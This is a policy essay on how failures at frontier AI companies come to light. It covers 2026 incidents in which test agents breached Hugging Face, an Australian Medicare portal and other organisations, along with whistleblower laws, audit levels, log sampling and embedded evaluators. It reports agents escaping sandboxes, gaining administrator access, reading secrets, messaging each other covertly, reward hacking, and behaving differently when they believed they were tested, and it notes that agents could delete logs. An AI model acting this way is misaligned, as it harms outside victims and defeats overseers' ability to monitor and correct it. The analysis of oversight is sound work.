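A monitor paid by the year has some incentive to keep finding problems. Gujarat's pollution auditors had the opposite incentive, because they kept their clients by finding none. In Albuquerque, New Mexico, the monitor estimated that reform would take four years and cost $4.5 million. Searchlight New Mexico reported that he had since collected more than $12 million, while police shootings had risen from nine in 2014 to 13 in a later year. Figures from two single years are weak evidence of a trend, and the department's delays could also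 have prolonged the work.

*What is a Consent Decree?*, by PORAC, a Californian association of police officers, puts monitors' fees at between $500,000 and $4 million a year, though PORAC's members are the people under oversight. The judge decides when a decree ends, largely on the monitor's evidence, although PORAC says the monitor decides. Fixed fees, or a date by which the judge must hear arguments for ending the decree, would reduce the monitor's incentive to prolong it. In 2021 the Justice Department adopted rules of this kind for future monitors.

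### The federal retreat of 2025

A monitor's power comes from the judge, but the Justice Department decides whether most cases reach a judge. In May 2025 it moved to drop its cases against Minneapolis and Louisville before either city's decree had taken effect. It also closed investigations of several other police forces, including those of Phoenix and Memphis, and withdrew its findings against them.

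Decrees already in force did not automatically end. In Ferguson, Missouri, the *Independent Monitor's 2025 Semiannual Status Report* (2025) went to a federal judge that summer and described sustained progress. Minneapolis remained under a separate agreement with the state of Minnesota, and that agreement has its own monitor. Chicago's decree came from a lawsuit by the Illinois attorney general, so the federal government could not withdraw it. The Council on Criminal Justice recommends giving state attorneys general the authority to investigate patterns of police misconduct, which would make such oversight less dependent on who is president.

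The retreat may also help answer the question that Goh's study left open. Phoenix and Memphis lost the prospect of a federal monitor because a new administration changed its policy, not because their policing had improved, much as some savings lenders lost their examiners when a regulator moved to Dallas. Researchers could compare how often police use force in the two cities and in similar cities already under decrees. The comparison would be imperfect because the cities under decrees had a head start on reform.

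## How failures at AI companies have come to light

No regulator had inspectors stationed inside the frontier AI developers in 2026, so outsiders depended on victims, journalists and the companies themselves to learn of failures. Between April and July, AI agents from three of these companies broke into at least eight outside organisations. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a long task without a person directing each step.) Every break-in happened during a test, and the testers had not meant the agents to break into a real organisation's systems.

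| Incident | Who noticed first | Who was told | From first breach to publicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, July 11–13 | Hugging Face | Hugging Face told law enforcement and the public by July 16; OpenAI told Hugging Face on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible | 5 days for the attack, 10 for OpenAI's part in it |
| OpenAI agent at an Australian Medicare portal, June 19 | OpenAI, by August 12 | OpenAI emailed the agency on September 10; the prime minister's office heard on September 19 | 14 weeks |
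| Anthropic's Claude models at three organisations, from April | Unclear; Irregular, a testing firm, told the affected AI companies in late July | Anthropic told the public on July 30 | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
| Google's Gemini at three companies, May | Apparently Irregular | Irregular told Google in late July; Google told the three companies and federal authorities | About 4 months |

### The attack on Hugging Face

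Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets that other developers share, found an intruder in its systems and stopped the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, described an attack by autonomous AI agents, but the company did not know whose model was behind them. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether its data was affected. On July 19 a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on its internal network. OpenAI's investigators found stolen Hugging Face credentials the following day, and the two companies worked out that they were probably investigating the same incident.

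OpenAI (2026) wrote in its public statement of July 21 that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This description is generous to OpenAI, because the alert concerned the agents' attack on OpenAI's own computers, and Hugging Face had already dealt with the intruder by then.

OpenAI had also missed earlier chances, according to its technical report of August 26. In late May an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages on an improvised message board and reaching the internet when they were not allowed to. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. After another alert on July 5, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software service. The responders took the service offline, tightened its security and let the tests resume two days later. The leaders responsible for incident response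 did not yet understand what the messages between agents meant. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, too, several people had seen signs of the damage, but nobody had connected them.

Three outside researchers then examined the agents' behaviour. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, another safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the three worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the work, according to CNBC (2026).

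The researchers say their inquiry covered June 26 to July 13. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to look only at July 7 to 13. Both periods leave out the warning signs in May and the company's response after the attack. Because OpenAI limited the period to be examined, the inquiry was not a fully independent audit.

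The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has since called for deeper inquiries, in which investigators could run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. Access to training data matters because the cause may lie there. OpenAI's own review found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting round obstacles in unintended ways, which no victim could have discovered.

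### The Medicare portal and the Irregular tests

In the Australian case, OpenAI asked an agent to research public spending on medicines as part of an internal test. The agent got into non-public files on a government statistics portal, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of emails and texts, which the government released in November, to reconstruct what followed.

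OpenAI documented the breach internally by August 12, 54 days after it happened. It took another 29 days to email a mailbox for security tips from the public. It told the Australian government it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Staff at the agency that runs Medicare found the email about 36 hours later, during a daily check of the mailbox, and took the portal offline on September 15.

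The agency did not rush to tell the public either, and a victim with weak security has its own reasons not to. On September 18 its head of information security wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree that nothing be published "without mutual agreement".

The breaches by Claude and Gemini came from tests run by Irregular, a security firm that AI companies use to assess their models. Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure of July 30, which covered three organisations and tests going back to April. Anthropic later reported a fourth incident.

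Google said it chose not to publish its case because Gemini had done no damage. Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* reports that the company confirmed the breaches only after The Wall Street Journal asked about them. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports Google's argument that its safety checks had worked as intended, since the model stopped once it identified the targets as real. Anthropic's model had not stopped. Google's argument would be easier to accept if someone outside the company and its contractor had checked it.

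### Where the first warning came from

Of the eight organisations, only Hugging Face, a technology company that uses AI to scan its own security data, is known to have raised the alarm itself. The Medicare agency has a 24-hour cyber security centre, yet it learned of the breach from OpenAI. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that an official investigation will examine why government systems missed it. Even Hugging Face could not identify its attacker, so it had nobody to complain about.

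Even so, that one victim's report led to the discovery of far more than one attack. OpenAI responded by reviewing billions of past training and test runs, and found the Medicare breach among them. Irregular contacted its clients in late July, after the news about Hugging Face broke, and may have reviewed its past tests for the same reason. These reviews might have come much later without the complaint, and Hugging Face might have looked like an isolated case if nobody had done them. The US Justice Department's inspector general likewise went from examining one disputed wiretap to auditing 29 applications.

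OpenAI's review was not an independent audit, however thorough it was, because OpenAI decided what counted as an incident and when to report it. Irregular was an outside tester, but its report to Google about the breaches was not much like an independent audit either. Irregular's testing environment had accidentally been connected to the internet, so it was also reporting its own mistake.

The press made the Gemini breaches public, but Google and Irregular had known about them for weeks. Journalists are useful when someone inside already knows about a breach and the company would rather not publish it, but they can rarely find one that nobody has noticed.

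We cannot tell from these cases what share of incidents come to light, because the table includes only breaches that someone has found or admitted.

### Who may report, and to whom

Laws on AI incidents try to make companies report serious events and protect employees who do so when the company won't. The main channels are:

| Channel | What it covers | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53: incident reports | Deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model or someone steals it; other catastrophic harm; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | California's Office of Emergency Services |
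| SB 53: whistleblower protection | Catastrophic dangers and breaches of SB 53 | The state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with power to act |
| EU AI Act: incident reports | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU whistleblower tool | Suspected breaches of the AI Act | The AI Office |
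| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US bill) | Breaches of federal law, substantial dangers to the public, and security lapses that could let foreign entities obtain AI technology | Federal agencies, Congress, or the employer's own managers |

Under SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Members of the public can also report one. But the definition is narrow. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face attack. The attack might still qualify under another category, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A company could dispute whether it does, and the dispute could outlast the 15-day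 deadline.

SB 53 reports also go to the state, not to the victim, so a developer could comply fully with the law and still leave an organisation like the Medicare agency waiting to be told.

The law's whistleblower protection covers employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. It may not cover a worried engineer on another team, or a safety researcher whose concern is serious but falls short of a "catastrophic risk". The law defines that as a risk that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

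The EU's reporting tool, which opened in November 2025, accepts anonymous reports in any official EU language. Since August 2026, EU law has also protected people from retaliation for reporting breaches of the AI Act. An engineer in San Francisco can send a report, but European law may not protect them from being fired. The AI Act's duties apply to models that companies supply in Europe, so it is unclear how far they cover a prototype that stays inside the company.

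The federal bill, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would protect current and former employees and contractors, and would let them seek reinstatement and double back pay. It would cover reports of dangers that break no law, which matters because few laws apply to AI. A second bill, the FRONTIER Act of July 2026, relies mainly on licensed outside verifiers.

None of these channels names an outside evaluator such as METR as someone an employee may safely talk to.

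### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On October 8, 2026, three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, publicly challenged OpenAI's decision to fire them the week before. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation.

Korbak and Balesni link their dismissals from OpenAI to their contacts with outside evaluators. Korbak was METR's main technical contact there. He wrote that OpenAI said it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but put nothing in writing, according to *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026). "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes the real reason was his warnings that people are losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him that he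 spoke too much to outside safety groups, and he denies leaking any of its intellectual property.

OpenAI disputes this. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company says that the three broke clear rules on sensitive information, that the breach went beyond what their letter described, and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

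Nobody outside OpenAI can judge between these accounts, because the company has not published the findings of its investigation. Carmen Segarra's dismissal by the New York Fed left the same uncertainty. Both sides could be partly right, since an employee may break a confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something the evaluator needs to know.

The effect on other staff depends on what they believe happened. Balesni wrote in a post, which CNBC quoted, that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. An evaluator inside a company learns much of what matters by talking to its staff. If staff cannot tell which conversations might get them fired, the cautious ones will stop having them. A written rule on what they may tell evaluators would protect staff and make a real leak easier to prove.

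Balesni and Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. That has not happened so far. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports.

### California's lawsuit and the federal inquiry

On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he alleges that the company missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, while assuring the public that it tested them under strict controls. The suit brings two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance, under older, general laws. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has found. No court has ruled on the allegations.

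OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but it told California's investigators of more than 80, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The figure is OpenAI's own and doesn't measure successful attacks. Without an overseer who could demand answers, the public would not have known about roughly two-thirds of the incidents.

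According to the complaint, an agent also escaped its test environment and contacted an outside chatbot on September 20, after OpenAI had strengthened its security. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours before anyone intervened. In August the company had said that it expected staff to pause a run if they could not rule out a serious problem within 30 minutes. If the allegation is right, OpenAI had improved its detection faster than its response.

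California is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation against each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, too little to deter a company that has raised tens of billions of dollars. But courts can count violations in ways that produce much larger totals, and an order to change how OpenAI tests its models could cost the company far more.

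The case also gives AI developers a reason not to search their records, since reporting what they find gives prosecutors more evidence. The FAA partly addresses this problem in American aviation by waiving penalties for many unintentional mistakes that pilots promptly report to a confidential system run by NASA. A similar system could reward AI developers for prompt reports while leaving them liable for incidents they hide.

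The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, has opened an industry-wide inquiry into AI companies. An FTC official confirmed it to Reuters on September 30. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so the attack may not have prompted it. The FTC can act against practices that have caused substantial harm or are likely to. Like California, it has no inspectors inside the companies, so both have to reconstruct events from documents the companies kept and answers they gave, either voluntarily or because they had to.

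### Risks with no complainant

The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was a prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. It had no customers, so before the attack nobody outside the company could have complained about its behaviour.

Some of the agents' most serious actions had no outside victim. They gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems and read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). If they had done only that, the public would know about it only if OpenAI had published it or an employee had risked their job to report it. The same would be true if a company found a dangerous flaw in a model doing its internal research and kept using the model.

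Harms that have not happened yet have no complainant either. Suppose a developer's practices carry a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster. The chance of ten years without one is about 90% (0.99 to the power of ten), so a decade without complaints would be only weak evidence that the practices were safe. An overseer who waited for a complaint would probably hear nothing for years, and the first one might come only after the disaster.

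SB 53 requires developers to submit private reports on internal use, normally every three months. These deal with part of this problem, but the developers write them themselves. Reports of near misses would give the state something more concrete to examine. Staff at OpenAI saw at least three near misses in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack but did not recognise how serious they were. A duty to report near misses would therefore have helped only if someone else had also been looking for them.

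## Outside audits of frontier AI companies

An outside auditor might have recognised the warning signs that OpenAI's staff misjudged, but only if the auditor had the right to see the company's internal tests. An auditor hired to check a product on sale would have had no reason to see those tests. What an AI audit can find therefore depends first on whether the auditor examines a model, a safety claim or the whole company.

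### A model, a claim or the whole company

To audit a model, auditors might give it several hundred hacking tasks and report how many it completes. A company's safety claim might be that a monitoring tool reads everything its AI agents do and alerts staff within ten minutes. To audit that claim, auditors would check that the tool covers every agent, plant some suspicious actions and time the alerts. In a general audit of the company, they would also ask who can overrule an alert, what staff did about the last one, and which of the company's models outsiders don't know about.

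Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue for looking at the whole company. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI models and would get more business if the idea caught on, but their reasons are good ones. They describe four ways in which a narrow audit can mislead even if every finding in it is correct:

- A company runs many models, and the one it submits may be the best behaved. It might never submit a prototype like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.
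- Settings change. Engineers may relax a filter or give the model a new tool the week after the auditors leave.
- Safe parts can make an unsafe whole. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm when software strings its answers together into a long task.
- A company may guard its public service well and its internal servers badly. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run it without any of the company's safeguards.

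They want auditors to examine a company's models, decision-making and computing hardware. Hardware matters because training a large model takes so much computing power that a full account of its use could expose a model the company had not mentioned.

But much of this is hard to measure. An auditor can count the hacking tasks a model completes, but there is no agreed test for whether a company's safety culture is sound. Brundage and colleagues accept that audits will achieve little without good standards to audit against.

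### Four levels of assurance

An auditor who has spent three weeks with one model should express less confidence than one who has spent three years inside the company. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels, so that readers can see how far to rely on an audit and what its auditors accepted without checking.

| Level | Length | Main access | Can find | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
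| 1, limited | A few weeks | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; its written reasoning; some documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Anything the company conceals |
| 2, moderate | Months | Some technical detail from inside the system; samples of logs; past incidents; staff interviews | Careless practice and cherry-picked test results | Faults in areas nobody sampled; secret training runs |
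| 3, high | Several years | The internals of all models; any system, process or decision | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of cheating |

They estimate very roughly that a Level 1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000, a Level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the upper levels several million dollars a year. They recommend Level 1 audits for frontier AI in general and, soon, Level 2 audits for the companies closest to the state of the art.

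In January 2026 they rated the best existing practice at Level 1. They thought Level 2 would be feasible by mid-2026, and that Levels 3 and 4 might be feasible in early and late 2027 respectively, but only if large investments began soon. At the time, developers that gave outsiders non-public access usually did so under one-off contracts whose terms the public seldom saw. These developers could heavily influence the timing and scope of the assessments and what the assessors published.

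The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack does not fit neatly into any of the levels. It was shorter than a typical Level 1 audit, yet it covered an internal incident that a Level 1 auditor might never hear about. Unlike these researchers, Level 3 auditors could look into any area that concerned them.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 was instead a periodic review of four companies. Reviewers who look at several companies can compare them, which an auditor hired by one company cannot easily do. A review done on a regular schedule can also cover models that companies never release, whereas a pre-launch test covers only the model being launched.

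Audits at the two lower levels can catch mistakes, but they are much less likely to catch fraud. An honest company could still learn a good deal from a Level 1 audit. But a dishonest company could pass one, so the public should place only limited trust in a company because it has had a Level 1 audit.

### What the law requires

Illinois was the first US state to require outside audits of frontier developers, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. The law, SB 315, dates from July 2026 and applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. From 2028, each must hire an auditor every year. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that this gives the field about a year and a half to build the expertise.

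Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. But a developer that dislikes a report can hire a different auditor the next year. Gujarat removed this weakness by assigning its pollution auditors by lottery. The auditor must disclose its employees' conflicts of interest, but the act does not expressly exclude an employee who owns shares in the developer.

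Auditors are entitled to all the material they reasonably need. The developer can make them read it on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. This protects trade secrets, but it would also make the auditor's work hard to inspect later, since inspectors of financial auditors rely on working papers.

The auditors check whether the developer has complied with the act, which mainly means publishing a safety framework and following it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the risks of internal use, but the developer decides what to promise on each. A company that keeps modest promises can therefore get a better report than one that falls short of ambitious ones. The auditors must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, and readers may learn more from that part of the report.

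Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state can ask for access, but the act allows redactions even then, so officials may not see the full text.

A bad audit report has no automatic consequence. The attorney general can sue a developer for breaking its own framework and seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million in less than half an hour. A developer that skips the audit faces the same maximum penalty, so one that expects a damning report might prefer to skip it and pay. Bad publicity, or a customer who insists on seeing the audit, may well deter developers more than the penalty.

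California, by contrast, has started by organising auditors without requiring anyone to hire them. In September 2026 its governor signed SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 creates a voluntary system of "independent verification organisations", according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, CIO Dive reports. BSA, a software industry group, welcomed an August amendment confirming that developers need not use a verifier, but still called the scheme premature. An auditor working in Illinois could also register in California, so California's standards may shape the audits that Illinois requires.

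Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). DLA Piper (2026) reports that Virginia has told its officials to study the idea.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. Its code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, also requires them to use independent outside evaluators. A signatory can skip this if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if a proper search finds nobody qualified. The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, a power that no US state in this comparison has given its regulators.

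On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised four layers of control: monitoring of its models, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator to check it as well, and a committee of independent directors to receive all the reports. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord names no common auditor or testing method. It has no legal force, although the signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

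The three arrangements that provide for outside auditors or evaluators compare as follows:

| | Illinois act | EU code of practice | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders check | Compliance with the act and the developer's own framework | The risks of a particular model | Whether controls and monitoring work |
| How often | Every year from 2028 | For each of the riskiest models, with exceptions | No interval set |
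| Who chooses and pays | The developer | The developer | The company |
| Who sees the results | The public, with redactions | The EU's AI Office; the public gets a summary where necessary | A committee of the company's board |
| After a bad result | Possible lawsuit and penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million | Possible restrictions on the model and fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The committee should see that the company fixes the problem |

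All three let the company choose who judges it. The accord could have given that choice to the independent directors, as US law does for financial audits, but under its published terms they only receive the reports.

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would set developers' duties according to their size and require independent audits for some, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) explains. The government would license competing verifiers and could revoke the licence of one whose work proved unreliable. This resembles Gujarat's rechecks more than anything in Illinois, because a verifier that was lenient to please one client would risk losing them all. The system's effectiveness would depend on how often the government checked the verifiers' work.

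Fathom (2026), a non-profit that has promoted this model, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, an OpenAI executive has endorsed the requirement for outside reviews. If Congress passed such a law, Illinois could accept compliance with it in place of its own rules, as long as the federal audits were at least equivalent.

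AI models can also change too quickly for a yearly audit. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They suggest examining slow-changing things, such as how a company makes decisions, once or twice a year, and reviewing each major release or serious incident when it happens. Software would monitor the settings that change daily, and a certificate would lapse when the conditions it was based on changed.

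### Drawing agent records by lot

Random audits suit AI agents because agents, unlike police officers on the street, can leave a detailed record of almost everything they do. Suppose a developer's agents produce a million records in three months, each the log of one task, and 50 of them show an agent doing something seriously wrong. Auditors draw 6% of the records at random, or 60,000. They have a 94% chance of missing any given bad record, so their chance of missing all 50 is about 0.94^50, or just under 5%, which gives them about a 95% chance of drawing at least one.

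If reviewers recognise only half of the bad records they read, each bad record has a 97% chance of being missed, and the chance of catching at least one falls to 78%. Reviewers would have to read about 116,000 records to bring that chance back to 95%.

The result also depends on how auditors draw the sample. They may find it easier to pick whole test runs, each containing thousands of records, because a single record makes little sense without the rest of its run. But if all 50 bad records came from one run, a 6% sample of runs would have only a 6% chance of including it. It is better to draw individual records and then read the whole run around any that look odd.

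At ten minutes a record, five people would need about a year to read 60,000 records, so software has to do most of the reading. Suppose a screening tool flags 90% of bad records and 1% of harmless ones. It would send about 10,000 records to human reviewers, 45 of them bad. Reviewers who recognised only half of the bad records would still find about 22, while reading a sixth as many records as the random sample required.

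However, if all 50 bad records involve a trick the tool cannot detect, it will flag none of them, and the reviewers will see only 10,000 false alarms. Auditors should therefore also read some records that the tool passed as harmless. A random sample of 10,000 of these would have about a 40% chance of including at least one of the 50. If the same problem recurred and auditors took a new sample every quarter, the chance would rise to about 87% over a year, or somewhat less if reviewers overlooked some bad records.

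Screening is expensive, and it can make auditors dependent on the company they are auditing. The Hugging Face inquiry used about $400,000 worth of AI processing, which OpenAI provided free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. That is about the price of a Level 1 audit. The screening model came from the same family as a model that took part in the attack. Related models might share blind spots, so auditors would do better to use at least one screening model from a different developer.

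This kind of sampling depends on complete records. If the company had never logged 30 of the 50 bad tasks, the chance of drawing a bad record would fall from 95% to 71%, and the auditors couldn't tell from the sample that any records were missing. The company also has to finalise the list of records before the auditors draw the sample, and the auditors have to draw it themselves. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight begins too late unless companies make records as events happen.

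Auditors can test whether the log of agents' tasks is complete by comparing it with the company's use of computing power. If the logged tasks account for only 80% of the computing power that agents used, the company should have to explain the rest. An agent with administrator-level access, which OpenAI's agents gained in July, might be able to delete the record of what it did. Keeping a copy of the logs that neither the agents nor the staff under audit can alter would reduce this risk.

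### What auditors find with more access

An experiment at Anthropic shows how much access can matter. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden aim. The model exploited known quirks in the systems that score its answers during training, even when this made the answers worse. For example, it added chocolate to recipes where chocolate did not belong. The researchers then asked four teams, who did not know about the aim, to find out what was wrong with the model.

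Three teams could examine the model's internal workings and search its training data, and all three found the aim within the three days allowed. The fourth team could only question the model and read its answers, and did not find the aim.

With only four teams and one model, the fourth team may have been less skilled or less lucky. The experiment also cannot show whether access to the internal workings or the training data helped more, because the successful teams had both. But a Level 1 auditor works under conditions not much better than the fourth team's, mainly because it can also see the model's written reasoning. The result is therefore a reason to doubt that such an auditor would notice an aim that a model had learned to hide.

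Illinois auditors can see what is "reasonably necessary" to judge compliance, but a developer could argue that this does not include a model's weights and training data. Brundage and colleagues recommend that when a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst and report accordingly, as financial auditors can when a client withholds evidence.

Developers have good reason to be careful, since thieves could steal the weights from an auditor who has a copy. One solution is a secure computing environment where auditors can run tests but cannot take anything away, and the company cannot see what they test. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried such a system, but Brundage and colleagues report that the trials used only small models that were not in commercial use.

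### Models that recognise tests

Access is also less useful if a model behaves differently when auditors are testing it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. The models tested are now old, and newer ones may well do better.

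A model can recognise a test without behaving better in it. But Google said that in the May break-ins Gemini stopped once it identified its targets as real. If so, its behaviour depended on whether it believed it was in a test, and that belief made it more dangerous. The opposite problem arises in an audit if a model acts more cautiously whenever it detects a test. It will then look safer than it is, much as some American counties had cleaner air on the days when the monitors were running.

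Auditors can make their tests more realistic, though each improvement may work only until models learn to spot it. They can also try to suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested, but this requires access to the model's internals, not just the ability to send it questions. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signals that seemed to represent this recognition, and the model then misbehaved somewhat more often.

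Auditors can avoid much of the problem of models recognising tests by randomly sampling records of their ordinary work. If the auditors choose the records weeks later, the model has no test to recognise while it is working. Auditors cannot learn from such samples how a model would act in a rare emergency, so they still need tests for dangers that have not yet arisen.

### The case for internal auditors

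Schuett argues in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* that developers should also have their own auditors. Internal auditors are employees, but they report to the board of directors instead of to the managers whose work they check. Banks and other large companies have long had them. Without them, directors learn most of what they know from the executives they are supposed to supervise. Schuett expects internal auditors at an AI company to find safety practices that don't work, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks, and hear concerns from staff.

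He also recognises that internal audit slows work down, that senior managers may capture it, and that its quality depends on the people who do it. Brundage and colleagues do not think internal auditors are independent enough to give outsiders credible assurance on their own.

The White House Accord calls for both an internal team and an outside auditor, which could share the work of checking agent records. Suppose the internal auditors read the 10,000 records that the screening tool flags each quarter and wrongly clear 15 of the 45 bad ones. If outside auditors re-read a random 5% of the cleared records, about 500 a quarter, they would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the year's 60 mistakes in their sample. This would give the internal auditors a reason to check every record carefully.

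## Evaluators working inside frontier AI companies

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the AI industry to slow its progress. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that his plan's first step was for companies to let independent evaluators work inside them. Amodei said these evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". The same day, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised evaluators there "employee-like access". AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from a group of organisations that assess AI, cites similar calls from Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft.

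Until recently, outsiders mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research studies whether AI models deceive their developers. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that pre-release tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem began much earlier in development. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator and stood to gain from this argument, but the US nuclear regulator stationed inspectors at power plants for reasons similar to the paper's.

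METR, the non-profit that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, has gained access in stages. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* quotes an early METR statement that it had tested models for Anthropic and OpenAI but had no formal arrangements with them. For a pilot review in 2025, Anthropic gave METR internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. Reviewers with this kind of access can follow up only on what the company shows them or what they think to ask about.

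### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

On October 15, Anthropic announced that six METR employees now had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk assessors. CNA reports that the company is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, but Anthropic can redact some passages. METR is in the top tier, with employee-like access and similar publishing rights.

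SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one of Anthropic's risk reports, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards.

A month later OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo and two others. Transluce evaluates how AI models behave, and Goodfire studies models' internal workings. The main terms are:

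| Evaluator | Work | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Internal systems, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No veto by Anthropic, which can redact narrow categories |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Model tests, including simulated attacks | More limited than METR's | Anthropic can approve reports by new evaluators |
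| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls | Selected models, data and staff | Two reports, after redactions |
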